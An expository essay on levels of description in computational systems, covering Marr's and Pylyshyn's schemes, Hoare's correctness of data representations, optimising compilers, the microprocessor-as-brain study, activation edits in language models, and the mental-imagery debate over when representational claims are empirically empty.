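# Levels of description in computational systems, and when a claim about internal representations is empirically empty

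## What are levels of description, and when is a claim empirically empty?

A level of description is a vocabulary for describing a system. People who study computers, brains and neural networks may describe the task a system performs, the steps and stored information it uses to perform the task, or the physical states it passes through. All of these descriptions can be true of one machine, but a statement in one vocabulary may have no obvious counterpart in another. This causes the most trouble for claims about representation. To test whether a program "stores the total so far", or whether a network "represents Texas", someone first has to decide which physical states would make the claim true. If that decision is so loose that no possible observation would count against the claim, the claim is empirically empty.

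A program that adds up a shopper's prices can be described at different levels. Given 3, 4 and 5, it prints 12. The first description covers only what the program does, which is turn a list of numbers into their sum. The second gives the procedure. The program sets a running total to zero, adds each price in order from front to back, and prints the total when the list runs out. After two prices, the total is 7. The third describes the hardware and doesn't mention prices. Cells in a memory chip hold charge or lack it, the pattern changes with each tick of a clock, and after some number of ticks certain segments of a display light up.

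The description by procedure is a functional description. It mentions data structures (here a list and a running total) and operations on them, without specifying the physical states and processes that store the data and carry out the operations. Those states and processes are the implementation. A mapping is a rule for which physical states count as which functional ones. In this machine, the rule might be that a row of four memory cells with charge in all but the first counts as a total of 7.

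### Marr's three levels

The best-known scheme of levels comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who explained it in *Vision* (1982) using the example of a supermarket cash register.

Marr's level of computational theory covers what the cash register does and why. The register adds instead of multiplying because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, two piles cost the same whether the shopper pays for them together or separately, and returning an item cancels its price. Marr took these conditions to define addition, though strictly, an arithmetic that rolls over from 999 to 0, as some counters do, obeys the same four algebraic laws. In *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) stress that the "why" depends on facts outside the machine. Their example is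 a group of brainstem cells that mathematically integrates signals for eye velocity to produce signals for eye position. Integration is the right operation because the position of a real eye is the integral of its velocity.

The level of representation and algorithm concerns how the register adds. The register needs a way to represent numbers and a procedure suited to that representation. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Powers of 10 are easy to spot in Arabic numerals and powers of 2 in binary, but multiplication is hard in Roman numerals. The level below is the hardware, which can differ even when the algorithm is the same. A child who adds columns from right to left and carries the tens may be following the same algorithm that the register's transistors carry out. Marr thought the three levels constrain one another only loosely, so some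 facts can be explained at only one level.

A description of the task alone can predict a surprising amount of a system's behavior, even when nobody understands how the system works inside. Large language models are trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), so they should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply Marr's scheme to these models in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* and report an example. GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29. The number 30 presumably appears more often in text.

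Marr's levels are different analyses of the same thing, rather than things of different sizes. A neuron, by contrast, is a part of a brain, and Bechtel and Shagrir call that relation one of organisation. "Implementation" is a relative term for the lower of the two descriptions being compared. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing AI consciousness, can therefore count Python code on a MacBook, C++ on a PC, and a person sorting index cards by hand as implementations of one algorithm, even though Python code is itself text that goes through several translations before it reaches the chip. Likewise, Ku and colleagues can put artificial neurons at the implementation level, even though an artificial neuron is a number that some program computes.

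### Pylyshyn's criterion

One can ask Marr's questions about almost anything, but the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn required more before granting that a system has a further level. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, his 1998 class notes, he says that describing a car in more or less detail is only a convenience, whereas economics has a real level of its own. The law of supply and demand holds whether money is coins, paper or codes on a network, and one could never discover it from a record of how currency physically moves. *Leveling the Field*, by Kersten, West and Brook, quotes a 1984 formulation of the test. There is a prima facie case for an independent level when one vocabulary cannot express some principle of a system's operation, a more abstract vocabulary can, and the terms of the two match up in many different ways.

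Pylyshyn illustrates levels of description with questions about an electro-mechanical calculator that prints its results. The explanation for faint printing is electrical or mechanical. But explaining why logarithms take longer for large numbers than for small ones, when sums take the same time whatever their size, requires mentioning the method of calculation. Explaining why the last digit is sometimes off by one involves the size of the registers in which the calculator keeps its numbers. Register size is not a physical property in the ordinary sense, because calculators built quite differently can share it. Similarly, LibreTexts' *The Cognitive Vocabulary* recounts that many arithmetic circuits in ENIAC, an early electronic computer, were electronic versions of units in mechanical calculators. The two kinds of machine differ physically, but both fit the same description in terms of arithmetic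 units.

Marr's scheme sorts the questions an investigator should ask, while Pylyshyn's criterion makes a level something a system could turn out to lack. Pylyshyn's idea is more useful for deciding whether describing a "running total" adds anything to describing the charge in memory cells. The first description adds something if, for instance, "the running time grows in step with the length of the list" holds for every machine that runs the program, while the same fact in terms of charge has to be stated separately for each machine.

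### Vehicle and content

Pylyshyn's three levels are physical, symbolic and semantic, where the semantic level concerns what a system's symbols are about. An imaginary box that transmits English in Morse code shows why that level needs separate treatment. An observer who doesn't know what the box is doing sees only electrical spikes, and notices that a double spike usually comes before a single one, with the order reversing only after a certain pattern of long and short pulses. A simulation that reproduced this behavior would be easy to build but would reveal next to nothing about the box. The double spike is the letter *i*, the single spike is *e* and the special pattern is *c*, so the regularity comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box transmitted French, the regularity would vanish even though the wiring was the same.

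Philosophers call an internal state that represents something a vehicle, and what the state is about its content. Here the spike is the vehicle and the letter is its content. Marr used "representation" for a whole system of notation, such as binary numerals. Work on neural networks uses the word in a sense closer to that of *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025), which defines a representation as a component inside a system whose function is to carry information about something outside it, and so to produce suitable behaviour. Rust on a gate carries information about past rain, but it is not a representation under this definition because carrying that information is not its function.

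Distinguishing the vehicle from its content prevents a common confusion. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers use "feature" both for a part of a network and for a property of its input, such as a curve in a picture. In the adding program, the charge in the memory cells is a vehicle, and its content is the number seven, or perhaps the cost of the goods so far. Someone can be right about the vehicle and wrong about the content, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

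### When a claim is empty

Whether anything could count against a claim depends on what people are able to observe. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, ask the reader to imagine two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up will not tell them apart. A magnet will. A definition of emptiness therefore has to name its class of evidence:

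> Let R be the set of all results that the agreed kinds of observation and intervention could give. A claim is empirically empty relative to R if it is compatible with every result in R.

Two claims are notational variants relative to R if they are compatible with exactly the same results in R. They differ in wording, but no result in R could support one over the other.

The usual evidence about a computing system is its input-output behaviour, its timing, recordings of its internal states, and interventions that change an internal state. One could claim that an adding machine goes through a list of prices from front to back, keeps a running sum in memory location M, and computes its answer from that sum. Three different machines could all add correctly. The front-to-back machine fits the claim. The back-to-front machine starts with the last price. The display-only machine keeps a front-to-back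 sum in M to show the customer, while a separate parallel circuit produces the answer it prints.

| Evidence, for the prices 3, 4 and 5 | Front-to-back | Back-to-front | Display-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed answer | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Time | three additions | three additions | three additions |
| Number in M after two prices | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Printed answer if someone sets M to 10 at that moment | 15 | 13 | 12 |

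The claim is empty relative to printed answers. Even a wrong answer would not refute it, since a machine can keep a correct sum and spoil it in the last step. Timing does not help in this case, although it sometimes does, as when a calculator is unusually quick with the logarithm of 1 and so may have that answer stored. A recording of M rules out the back-to-front machine, but only the intervention detects the display-only machine, where the sum is present but does not affect the answer. The same claim, untestable from printed answers, is therefore easy to test with the recording and the intervention.

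All of this assumes that the observer settled in advance where M is and which pattern of charge counts as 7. Suppose instead that the claim is only that *some* reading of the machine's states yields the sum so far. The price list is still in memory, so a defender can propose a reading that takes the first two prices from the list, adds them, and calls the result the machine's running total. That reading succeeds on the back-to-front machine too. Because the addition happens in the reading, no recording of any machine that keeps its list can refute the claim. Pylyshyn's *Computation and cognition* (1980) calls the general danger the "degrees of freedom" problem, in which a theory fits any data because its author can adjust enough of its parts afterwards.

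An empty claim can still be true. Before anyone owned a magnet, the claim "this filing is magnetised" could not be tested, though it was true of one filing. A claim is shown to be false when a result it ruled out occurs, as when a machine said to multiply the prices prints 12 instead of 60. "The machine will total a million prices correctly" is merely unproved until someone runs it, because we already know what result would refute it. "The machine handles prices in an organised way" is vague because nobody has settled what would count against it, and a sharper version might prove true, false or empty. More data of the same kind can settle an unproved claim, but settling an empty one requires either a new kind of evidence or a tighter restriction on the mapping.

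### The parts of a neural network

A neural network is a program whose detailed behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training process adjusts. It works in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and computes another. In symbols, with x for the input and L for the number of layers:

a₀ = x,  aₗ = fₗ(aₗ₋₁) for l = 1, …, L,

and the last list, a_L, is the output. The lists in between are the network's activations, and since each is an ordered list of numbers, one can treat it as a vector, a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries.

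Most language models are transformers, which keep one such vector for every token of the text. Each layer takes in these vectors and adds its own output to them. Gemma-3-4B-it, a small model from Google, has 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers. Its activations on a sentence form a grid, with a column for each token and a row for each layer. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) built *MicroLens*, a tool for reading and editing these activations.

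A direction in activation space is a vector of length one, d. The dot product h·d measures how far an activation h extends along it. A single neuron corresponds to the direction of one axis, but many researchers suspect that networks encode most properties along directions that mix many neurons, with different properties on nearly perpendicular directions. If o is a direction for "Texas" and n a direction for "California", then the edit

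h′ = h − (h·o)o + s|h·o|n

removes the Texas part of h and adds a California part, whose size depends on the strength s. To change an activation while the network runs means just this: compute up to some layer, put h′ in place of h, and let the remaining layers carry on from there.

Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin" with a probability of 92%. That answer is compatible with two explanations. The network may work out that Dallas is in Texas and then look up the capital of Texas, or training may have created a direct link from Dallas to Austin. They then made the swap at the word "Dallas", after layer 21, and the model answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 89%. A direct link from Dallas to Austin gives no reason to expect that. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had introduced the example in *On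 the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it seems to work in other models too. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that suppressing a cluster of "Texas" neurons in Llama 3.1 8B makes the model name the capitals of other states.

By the standards of Joshi and colleagues, such an edit shows that changing the activation there changes the answer under the conditions tested. It leaves open whether the model also has other routes to "Austin". But an edit can show whether the model uses a piece of information, which reading the grid cannot. In Gemma, "Texas" is also legible at the final token, where the answer appears, yet across a few hundred questions of this type, Zahedi and colleagues found that the model does not use the state or country at that position. The final token is like the display-only machine in that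 the right information is legible there but plays no part in producing the answer.

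## How can a data structure exist in a program but not in the machine that runs it?

A program for a board game may keep its board as a grid of 4 rows and 5 columns. Computer memory offers only a long series of cells, each with a single number as its address, so the program has to fit the grid into that series. A common way is to store one row after another. If the grid starts at address 1000, the cell in row r and column c, counting both from zero, goes to address

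1000 + 5r + c

The top row takes up addresses 1000 to 1004, the next row 1005 to 1009, and the last cell, (3,4), is at 1019.

The memory layout preserves some relations between cells but not others. Cell (0,4) ends the top row and cell (1,0) begins the row below. They sit at opposite edges of the board, but their addresses, 1004 and 1005, are adjacent. Cells (0,0) and (1,0) touch on the board but are five addresses apart.

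| Statement | On the grid | In the series of addresses |
|---|---|---|
| (0,4) is next to (1,0) | True only in memory, so false here | True: 1004 and 1005 |
| (0,0) is next to (1,0) | True | False: 1000 and 1005 |
| (1,2) is the only cell between (0,2) and (2,2) | True | False: 1007 is one of nine addresses between 1002 and 1012 |
| The arrangement is two-dimensional | True: a cell's position takes two numbers | False: it takes one |

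Memory addresses are also an abstraction over the hardware. Consecutive addresses can belong to different memory chips, so data stored at them may not be physically close together.

The 20 stored numbers could be a 4-by-5 grid, 5 rows of 4, or a list of 20 prices. The 4-by-5 description is true because of how the program uses the addresses. To move a piece down one square, it adds 5 to the address. To move a piece right, it adds 1, but only after checking that the piece is not already in column 4. Without that check, a piece could move off the right edge at 1004 and reappear on the left at 1005. A program that treated the same memory as 5 rows of 4 would add 4 to move down.

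An intervention can distinguish these two programs. Suppose each has an operation that smooths the grid by replacing every number with the average of itself and its neighbours above, below, left and right. If someone changes the number at address 1005 and then runs the operation, the change affects the results at 1000, 1005, 1006 and 1010 in a grid with 4 rows of 5, but at 1001, 1004, 1005, 1006 and 1009 in a grid with 5 rows of 4. So the claim that the memory holds a 4-by-5 grid is not empirically empty, even though nobody could confirm it by looking at the numbers alone. The same need for operations arises when psychologists model mental images as arrays.

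The grid claim also doesn't depend on this layout. A program could store the board column by column, with cell (r, c) at 1000 + r + 4c. Then (0,0) and (1,0) are neighbours in memory, and moving down one row adds 1 to the address. Every statement about the grid stays true while the statements about addresses change. Pylyshyn's criterion for a separate level requires this sort of independence.

### Hoare's account of a correct representation

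A programmer who wants to think about grids and ignore memory addresses needs some guarantee that the stored data will always behave like a grid. *Proof of correctness of data representations* (Hoare, 1972) gives a method for proving this. *Design Obligations for Software, with Examples from Data Abstraction and Adaptive Systems* (Shaw, 2025) lists what the method requires: a rule for which states of the implementation are legal, a function from legal states to the abstract values they represent, and proofs about each operation.

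One example is a queue, where items join at the back and leave from the front. A stack works like a pile of plates, where one can add or take a plate only at the top. A programmer can build a queue from two stacks, called In and Out. A new item goes on top of In. To remove an item, the program takes the top of Out. If Out is empty, the program first moves everything from In to Out, one item at a time, which reverses the order and puts the oldest item on top.

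The abstraction function is the rule for which queue a given pair of stacks represents. Here the rule is to read Out from top to bottom and then In from bottom to top:

rep(Out, In) = Out followed by the reverse of In

| Operation | Out, top first | In, top first | Queue represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a, b and c | empty | c, b, a | a, b, c |
| Remove an item (the program returns a) | b, c | empty | b, c |
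| Add d | b, c | d | b, c, d |

The central requirement is that operating and then mapping gives the same result as mapping and then operating. The course notes *Model-based specifications for functional programs* write it as an equation. If s is a state of the implementation, op is what the program does to that state, and op* is the matching operation on the abstract value, then

rep(op(s)) = op*(rep(s))

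In the last row of the table, the program puts d on top of In, and the resulting stacks map to the queue b, c, d. Mapping the old stacks first gives the queue b, c, and adding d at the back also gives b, c, d. Mathematicians say that such a diagram commutes. The two results have to match for every legal state, and the proof for this queue is short. Putting an item on top of In puts it at the end of the reverse of In, and so at the back of the queue. Taking the top item off Out removes the front of the queue. Moving the items from In to an empty Out changes both stacks but leaves the queue as it was, even though this transfer may take more work than anything else the machine does.

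The notes add a requirement about outputs. If f is an operation that reports something and f* is its abstract counterpart, then f(s) = f*(rep(s)). This prevents the abstraction function from doing computation that the program should do. For example, a program might only log each request ("add a", "add b", "remove"), while the abstraction function replays the log to find the current queue. The equation for changes of state holds trivially, because each request adds one line to the log and one step to the replay. But when a user asks for the item at the front, the program must return *b*, so it has to replay the log too. The reading that found a running total in any stored list of prices did not have to meet this requirement, since no output depended on the total.

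Legal states matter because some operations work only if certain combinations never occur. Suppose the programmer adds a fast operation that reports the front item by looking at the top of Out. If Out is empty and In contains c, b, a, the operation would wrongly report an empty queue. The programmer can prevent this by requiring that Out is never empty while In contains something. An item that joins an empty queue then goes straight onto Out, and a removal that empties Out triggers the transfer immediately. Such a rule is called a representation invariant. It must hold at the start and after every operation, though as Shaw notes it may fail briefly during one. The programmer then has to prove the equations only for states that satisfy the invariant.

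Different legal states can represent the same abstract value. The Princeton University lecture slides *16 module equivalence* show this with sets of numbers stored as lists. Without an invariant, the lists 1, 2, 3 and 1, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3 both represent the set {1, 2, 3}. An invariant that bans duplicates excludes the longer list, but 4, 5 and 5, 4 still represent the same set, because the order of the elements is part of the implementation and not of the set.

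An abstract description can also contain more information than the machine stores. The course notes describe a program that reports the average of all the numbers it has received but stores only their sum and count. The most obvious abstract description is the full list of numbers, but the program stores a sum of 15 and a count of 3 whether it received 2, 4 and 9 or 5, 5 and 5, so no function could recover the list from what is stored. The notes therefore allow an abstraction relation, which links one machine state to several possible abstract values. The list is useful for stating what the program should do, but it can't be found in the program's memory.

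Hoare's condition shows that an abstract description fits an implementation, but not that it is the only one that fits. The notes remark that someone could prove the same code correct against two different models. If users can only add items, remove them without seeing them, and check whether any are left, a count of items describes the two stacks as correctly as a queue does. Descriptions can also be layered. *Abstraction and Verification in Alphard* (Wulf, London and Shaw, 1976) presents a programming language designed around Hoare's method, in which the implementation of one abstraction can use lower-level abstractions, each with its own proof. For example, a queue may be built from stacks, the stacks from arrays, and the arrays from addresses.

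### Same outputs, different insides

Another programmer might keep the queue as a single chain of items in order of arrival, and walk along the whole chain to add each new item at the end. Both programs satisfy Hoare's condition for the same abstract queue, so they return the same items for any sequence of additions and removals, and more testing of this kind can't tell them apart. Computer scientists call two implementations observationally equivalent when no program that uses them only through the agreed operations can get different outputs from them. The claim "this queue consists of two stacks" is therefore empty relative to outputs alone.

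A program can treat a queue as a single list while the machine stores it as a pair of lists. This separation is deliberate, because it lets engineers replace one queue with a better one without breaking the software that relies on it. Grodin, Li and Harper (2025), in *Abstraction Functions as Types*, treat a data type as a private implementation, a public behaviour and an abstraction function from the first to the second. In the queue, the pair of lists is private and the single list it represents is public. They prove that swapping one private implementation for another cannot change the behaviour of the surrounding program, and they count running time as private too. *Potential Functions as Types* (2026) makes the same point about queues. The usual specification fixes a queue's behaviour completely but places no limits on its running time, so a programmer who wants a guarantee about running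 time has to add one.

The two queues differ in how long their operations take. Suppose a user adds 1,000 items and then removes them all. In the chain, the first addition walks past no items, the second past one and the last past 999, for a total of 499,500 steps. The two-stack queue, in its original version, puts each item on a stack twice and takes it off twice, for a total of 4,000 stack operations. The first removal accounts for 2,001 of these because it has to transfer every item. Timing the operations would show additions getting steadily slower for the chain, and quick additions followed by one slow removal for the stacks.

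Timing can still mislead, since a programmer could add delays to make one design's timing match another's. Inspecting memory is more direct. At the end of the example above, the two-stack program holds b and c in one stack and d in the other, while the other program holds b, c and d in one chain. To see this, the inspector must know how each program marks the top of a stack or the next link of a chain. Similarly, the two layouts of the grid give the same answers in every game, but processors fetch memory in blocks of neighbouring addresses, so a program can usually add up a very large grid faster by reading it in the order it was stored.

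### Variables that disappear

In the two-stack queue, the machine holds something for the abstraction function to map, but sometimes a machine holds nothing to map. A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into instructions for the machine. Assaiante and Di Luna (2022) explain in *Where Did My Variable Go?* that an optimising compiler preserves only a program's externally visible effects, such as its output. It may reorder steps and merge or drop variables.

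If the programmer writes the prices 3, 4 and 5 into the adding program's source code, a compiler may work out the sum in advance and produce a program that only prints 12. "The running total is 7 after two prices" is true of the source program, given the rules of its language, but nothing in the compiled program corresponds to that total or to the moment after two prices.

Assaiante and Di Luna found an example in gcc, a widely used compiler. A short program sets two variables, j and k, to 0, and uses j only when multiplying it by k to select an entry in a table. Since j is 0, the product is always 0, so gcc substitutes 0 for the product and doesn't store j anywhere in the running program. Programmers inspect variables with a debugger, which pauses a program and displays its state in terms of the source code. For j, the debugger showed only that the compiler had optimised it out.

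A compiler also produces debug information, a record of how names in the source relate to the machine, and gcc could have included the fact that j is 0. When Assaiante and Di Luna moved the line that sets j to an earlier point, the machine instructions stayed the same, but the debug information changed and the debugger began to display the value. The instructions never store j anywhere, so the displayed 0 comes from the debug information or, in the terms used earlier, from the mapping.

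More broadly, they wanted to work out when a missing variable is a compiler defect and when it is an inevitable result of optimisation. They found no general test, so they looked for cases where a value ought to be available. For example, if a program passes a variable to a function outside the code being compiled, the compiler has to preserve the value, since changing it could change what the program does. Using three such expectations, they found about 38 defects in the compilers gcc and clang and in their debuggers, 24 of which developers had confirmed. The expectation about outside functions fits the definition of emptiness, since a compiler may erase a variable as long as no permitted observation from outside depends on it.

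### A microprocessor under the tools of neuroscience

The debugger's users can look up what j was supposed to be in the source code, but neuroscientists have no source code for the brain. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) asked how much the standard methods of neuroscience would reveal about a machine whose design is already known. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's video game console. Another team had photographed the chip's silicon and reconstructed the wiring of its 3,510 transistors. The resulting simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

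Engineers know what a good explanation of this chip looks like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves numbers among small stores called registers or sends them to a unit that does arithmetic. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the analyses would lead towards that description. They used three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, in place of an animal's behaviours. The simulation ran ten seconds of each game with nobody playing.

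In one experiment, they disabled the transistors one at a time by forcing each permanently on, and checked whether the system could still draw the first frame of each game. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference. Another 1,560 were necessary for all three games, 200 for exactly two, and 186 for only one. (These counts total 3,511, one more than the chip has, so one of them is presumably off by one.) A neuroscientist who found that damage to one spot abolished one behaviour might conclude that the spot specialises in that behaviour, and by the same reasoning some of the 186 transistors would specialise in *Donkey Kong*.

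Even a transistor whose failure stops only *Donkey Kong* carries out a simple function, such as part of an addition, and not one specific to that game. Its failure may stop one game and spare another because the games use the processor differently as they start up. The experiment shows that disabling the transistor causes the game to fail. But *Donkey Kong* is a program stored outside the processor, and the experiment doesn't provide a rule for relating the program's parts to the transistors. Jonas and Kording suggest that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the processor had been repeating a single mathematical operation.

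The other analyses also produced tidy results. Some transistors switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the latest pixel, much as cells in the visual system respond to particular stimuli. But none of the five examples Jonas and Kording show directly helped set brightness. Average activity within regions of the chip had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into apparent types, including one whose members store information, although the chip physically has only one type of transistor.

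Some results were closer to the truth. Granger causality, a method that tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another, correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that collects results of arithmetic. In *Pitfall*, however, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Another analysis compressed the activity of all the transistors into six patterns, some of which closely followed the processor's clock or the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Those signals are real and important, but Jonas and Kording could recognise them only because they compared the six patterns with 25 signals whose purposes they already knew.

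The obvious objection is that brains differ from processors, and Jonas and Kording accept many of the differences. Neurons are analog, work in parallel on a huge scale and typically have far more inputs than a transistor, and the brain evolved rather than being designed by a small team. But Jonas and Kording reply that many differences ought to make the chip easier to understand, since it is small, has few modules and behaves the same way every time. That is reasonable, but a method could still fail on the chip because it relies on some feature that brains have and chips lack, such as neighbouring cells with similar jobs. Jonas and Kording doubt that brains are that orderly, but an experiment on a chip cannot show whether they are.

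Jonas and Kording's choice of behaviours is also open to criticism, because starting up a game involves many kinds of computation at once and a careful experimenter would prefer a task that isolates one. They agree, but add that neuroscientists can rarely isolate a single computation in a brain. Their results therefore count against applying these methods to complicated behaviour and expecting to discover the design, but don't show how well the methods would work in a better-controlled experiment.

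*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) concludes that the study had enough data but lacked a prior theory of which structures perform which computational roles. The comparison with the 25 known signals supports this, as does Jonas and Kording's remark that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained any. But Jonas and Kording also wanted better experiments, in which the investigator controls exactly which code the processor runs. With both the theory and that control, an investigator could pick out a suspected adder, decide in advance which voltages count as which numbers, feed it pairs of numbers, and check whether the output voltages stand for the sums. This is Hoare's condition with transistors as the implementation, and researchers now apply a version of it to neural networks.

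## What did the dispute over mental images show?

Jonas and Kording could check their results against the known design of a chip. Psychologists have no such design for the mind, and in the 1970s they began a long argument over which data structure people use when they imagine seeing something. Some held that a mental image is laid out like an array. Others replied that it could just as well be a set of statements, and that the experiments did not favour the array.

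Hardly anyone in the dispute denied that people have the experience of seeming to see something absent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* separates this experience from the picture-like representations that some theories use to explain it. The dispute was about those representations, and so about vehicles. A thought about a long road need not have a long vehicle, just as the words "nine miles" take up no more room on a page than "five miles".

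### Functional space and the island map

The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn started by comparing mental images to pictures on a computer screen. A program can store a drawing as numbers and display it when needed. Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979) proposed that the mind similarly uses information in long-term memory to build a temporary display, which other processes then inspect. Their computer simulation drew an image by filling in cells of an array, which stood for a "visual buffer" that people also use when they see.

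Each part of such a display represents a part of the object. The back of an imagined car represents the back of the car, whereas "my" in the phrase "my car" doesn't represent any part of the car. A display must also give a shape some size and orientation, which a statement can leave out.

The display need not occupy physical space. Pylyshyn (2002), in *Mental imagery*, quotes Kosslyn's later explanation that it can be like an array in a computer, which is spatial only in the way a program uses it. Kosslyn called this a functional space, and the 4-by-5 board in memory is an example.

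If mental images have distances, people should take longer to shift their attention between points that are farther apart in an image. Kosslyn found this in 1973, but the longer distances in his experiment also had more objects along the way. A network of linked facts would give the same result, because reaching a distant fact would mean following more links. *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information* (Kosslyn, Ball and Reiser, 1978) therefore separated distance from the number of objects.

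In their best-known experiment, people learned to draw a map of a fictional island with seven landmarks, such as a hut, a tree and a rock. The distances between the 21 pairs of landmarks all differed by at least half a centimetre. Borst, Kosslyn and Denis (2006), in *Different cognitive processes in two image-scanning paradigms*, add that no other landmark lay between the members of a pair. Participants pictured the map and focused on a landmark the experimenter named. They then heard another word, which half the time named something on the map. If it did, they had to scan to that place and press a button on arriving; otherwise, they had to press a different button.

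The farther apart the landmarks were, the longer people took. The increase was linear, as if attention moved at a steady speed:

t = a + d/v

Here d is the distance on the map, v is the scanning speed, and a is the time for everything else, such as hearing the word and pressing the button. A control group also pictured the map and focused on a landmark, but they only had to say whether the word named something on the map, and they could do so with or without consulting the image. Distance did not affect their response times.

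In another experiment, people studied drawings of faces and found out how large to imagine each one only after the drawing was gone. They took longer to scan from the mouth to the eyes when they imagined a larger face. They can't have stored this difference while studying the drawing, because they didn't yet know the size. Kosslyn and colleagues concluded that images preserve distances.

### Why an array does not explain the times

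Pylyshyn accepted these measurements but denied that a functional space explains them. Suppose a row of an array has the church in column 1, the tree in column 3 and the beach in column 9. A program can read the church's cell and then the beach's without reading any in between, and this takes no longer than going from the church to the tree. The time grows with distance only if a programmer adds a rule that the program must step through every cell on the way. The array is the same with or without the rule, so the prediction comes from the rule.

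An object moving across a real surface at a steady speed takes longer to travel eight centimetres than two because of the laws of physics, so nobody has to add a rule. A theorist who is free to add rules can attach them to any format. Pylyshyn's example is an ordered list of place names, with a rule that going from one name to another means passing through the names between them. He admits that this is ad hoc, but no more so than the stepping rule for the array. A list of sentences that give distances would also work, with a rule to wait longer before answering when the distance is greater. The table compares these options, assuming a tenth of a second per operation or per centimetre.

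| Theory | Church to tree | Church to beach | Why the times differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Array with direct access | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | They don't |
| Array with a stepping rule | 0.2 s | 0.8 s | Added rule |
| List of sentences with a waiting rule | 0.2 s | 0.8 s | Added rule |
| Physical surface, steady speed | 0.2 s | 0.8 s | Physics |

Pylyshyn concludes that the spatial claim explains the scanning times only if it is literal. Longer imagined distances would then correspond to longer stretches of brain tissue, and evidence about the brain could refute the claim. If "functional space" means only that people behave as though they were crossing a space, the claim merely restates the data.

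This is right about arrays, but a processing rule can be a fact about a system that an experiment can detect, as it was for the board program. Kosslyn and colleagues made a related reply in 1979, arguing that the spatial level may still be the right one for explaining what people do, even if simpler operations make up the spatial structure, as they make up a subroutine in a program. That defence requires the rule to hold across different tasks, and Pylyshyn had evidence that it doesn't.

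### Do people have to scan?

Pylyshyn proposes instead that people who try to imagine something use what they know about seeing it, and reproduce as much of that as they can. He calls this knowledge tacit because people often can't put it into words. Someone who imagines a performance of the Minute Waltz and finishes in ten seconds hasn't done what the experimenter asked. Likewise, people who imagine scanning a map know that longer distances take longer to cross. The regularity in their response times would then come from what the images are about, just as the pattern in the Morse code box's spikes comes from a spelling rule.

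Pylyshyn tests this by changing what people believe or how they understand the task. If the results change in a way that makes sense given the new belief, they are what he calls cognitively penetrable, and they don't reveal a fixed mechanism. With Liam Bannon, he showed people a real map with lights at the landmarks, where each light went off as the next came on. People then imagined the map and pressed a button each time they could "see" the next light. Their response times were unrelated to the distance between landmarks.

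These people may have had no reason to scan. In another experiment, participants again focused on one landmark and then turned to another, but they had to give the compass direction from the new landmark back to the old one. They had to attend to the new place to answer, and distance still had no effect.

Richman, Mitchell and Reznick gave people a map with two equally long roads, one with a sign reading 80 miles and the other 20. People took longer to scan the road marked 80. Kosslyn and colleagues reply that people can obviously alter their times, but that this doesn't show they did so in the original experiments. Their own participants rarely guessed that distance and time mattered, and those who did showed the same pattern as everyone else. In a study by Spoehr and Williams, people judged whether three landmarks on an imagined map lay in a straight line. Their times rose with distance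 even though the instructions never mentioned scanning.

These findings are good evidence that participants weren't just trying to please the experimenter. They are weaker evidence that participants weren't using tacit knowledge, since people could do that without trying to please anyone.

The experiment with lights refutes the claim that attention always has to cross the space between two imagined places, but it doesn't refute the 1979 model. That model could shift an image in small steps, or it could "blink", erasing the image and drawing a new one in the right position in a time that doesn't depend on distance. It can therefore explain times that increase with distance by shifts, and times that don't by blinks. Unless there is a way to predict which method people will use, neither result can be evidence against the model.

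The tacit-knowledge account has a similar weakness, because it can explain either result. If imagined scanning resembles real scanning, the explanation is that people knew how scanning works, and if it doesn't, Pylyshyn says the obvious explanation is that they lacked the knowledge or misunderstood the instructions. But he does limit the account. People take longer to compare two drawings of an object the more one is turned relative to the other, and he thinks this effect probably doesn't depend on beliefs. He attributes it to the demands of the computation and the limits of working memory.

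Later experiments did not remove the difficulty. Borst and Kosslyn (2008) found that scanning rates for imagined and visible displays were highly correlated, and took this as evidence that images and perceived objects have similar representations. But people with a tacit sense of how fast they scan might produce the same correlation. Borst and colleagues had also concluded that two standard versions of the scanning task produce straight-line graphs of time against distance for different reasons, since people mostly transform the image in one version and mostly move their attention in the other. A straight line therefore doesn't show which process produced it.

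### Anderson's mimicry argument

John Anderson thought the problem was more general. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978), he argues that nobody can evaluate a claim about a representation without knowing which processes operate on it. A testable theory must therefore specify both a representation and a process. If a theorist changes the representation, a compensating change in the process can leave all the predicted behaviour unchanged.

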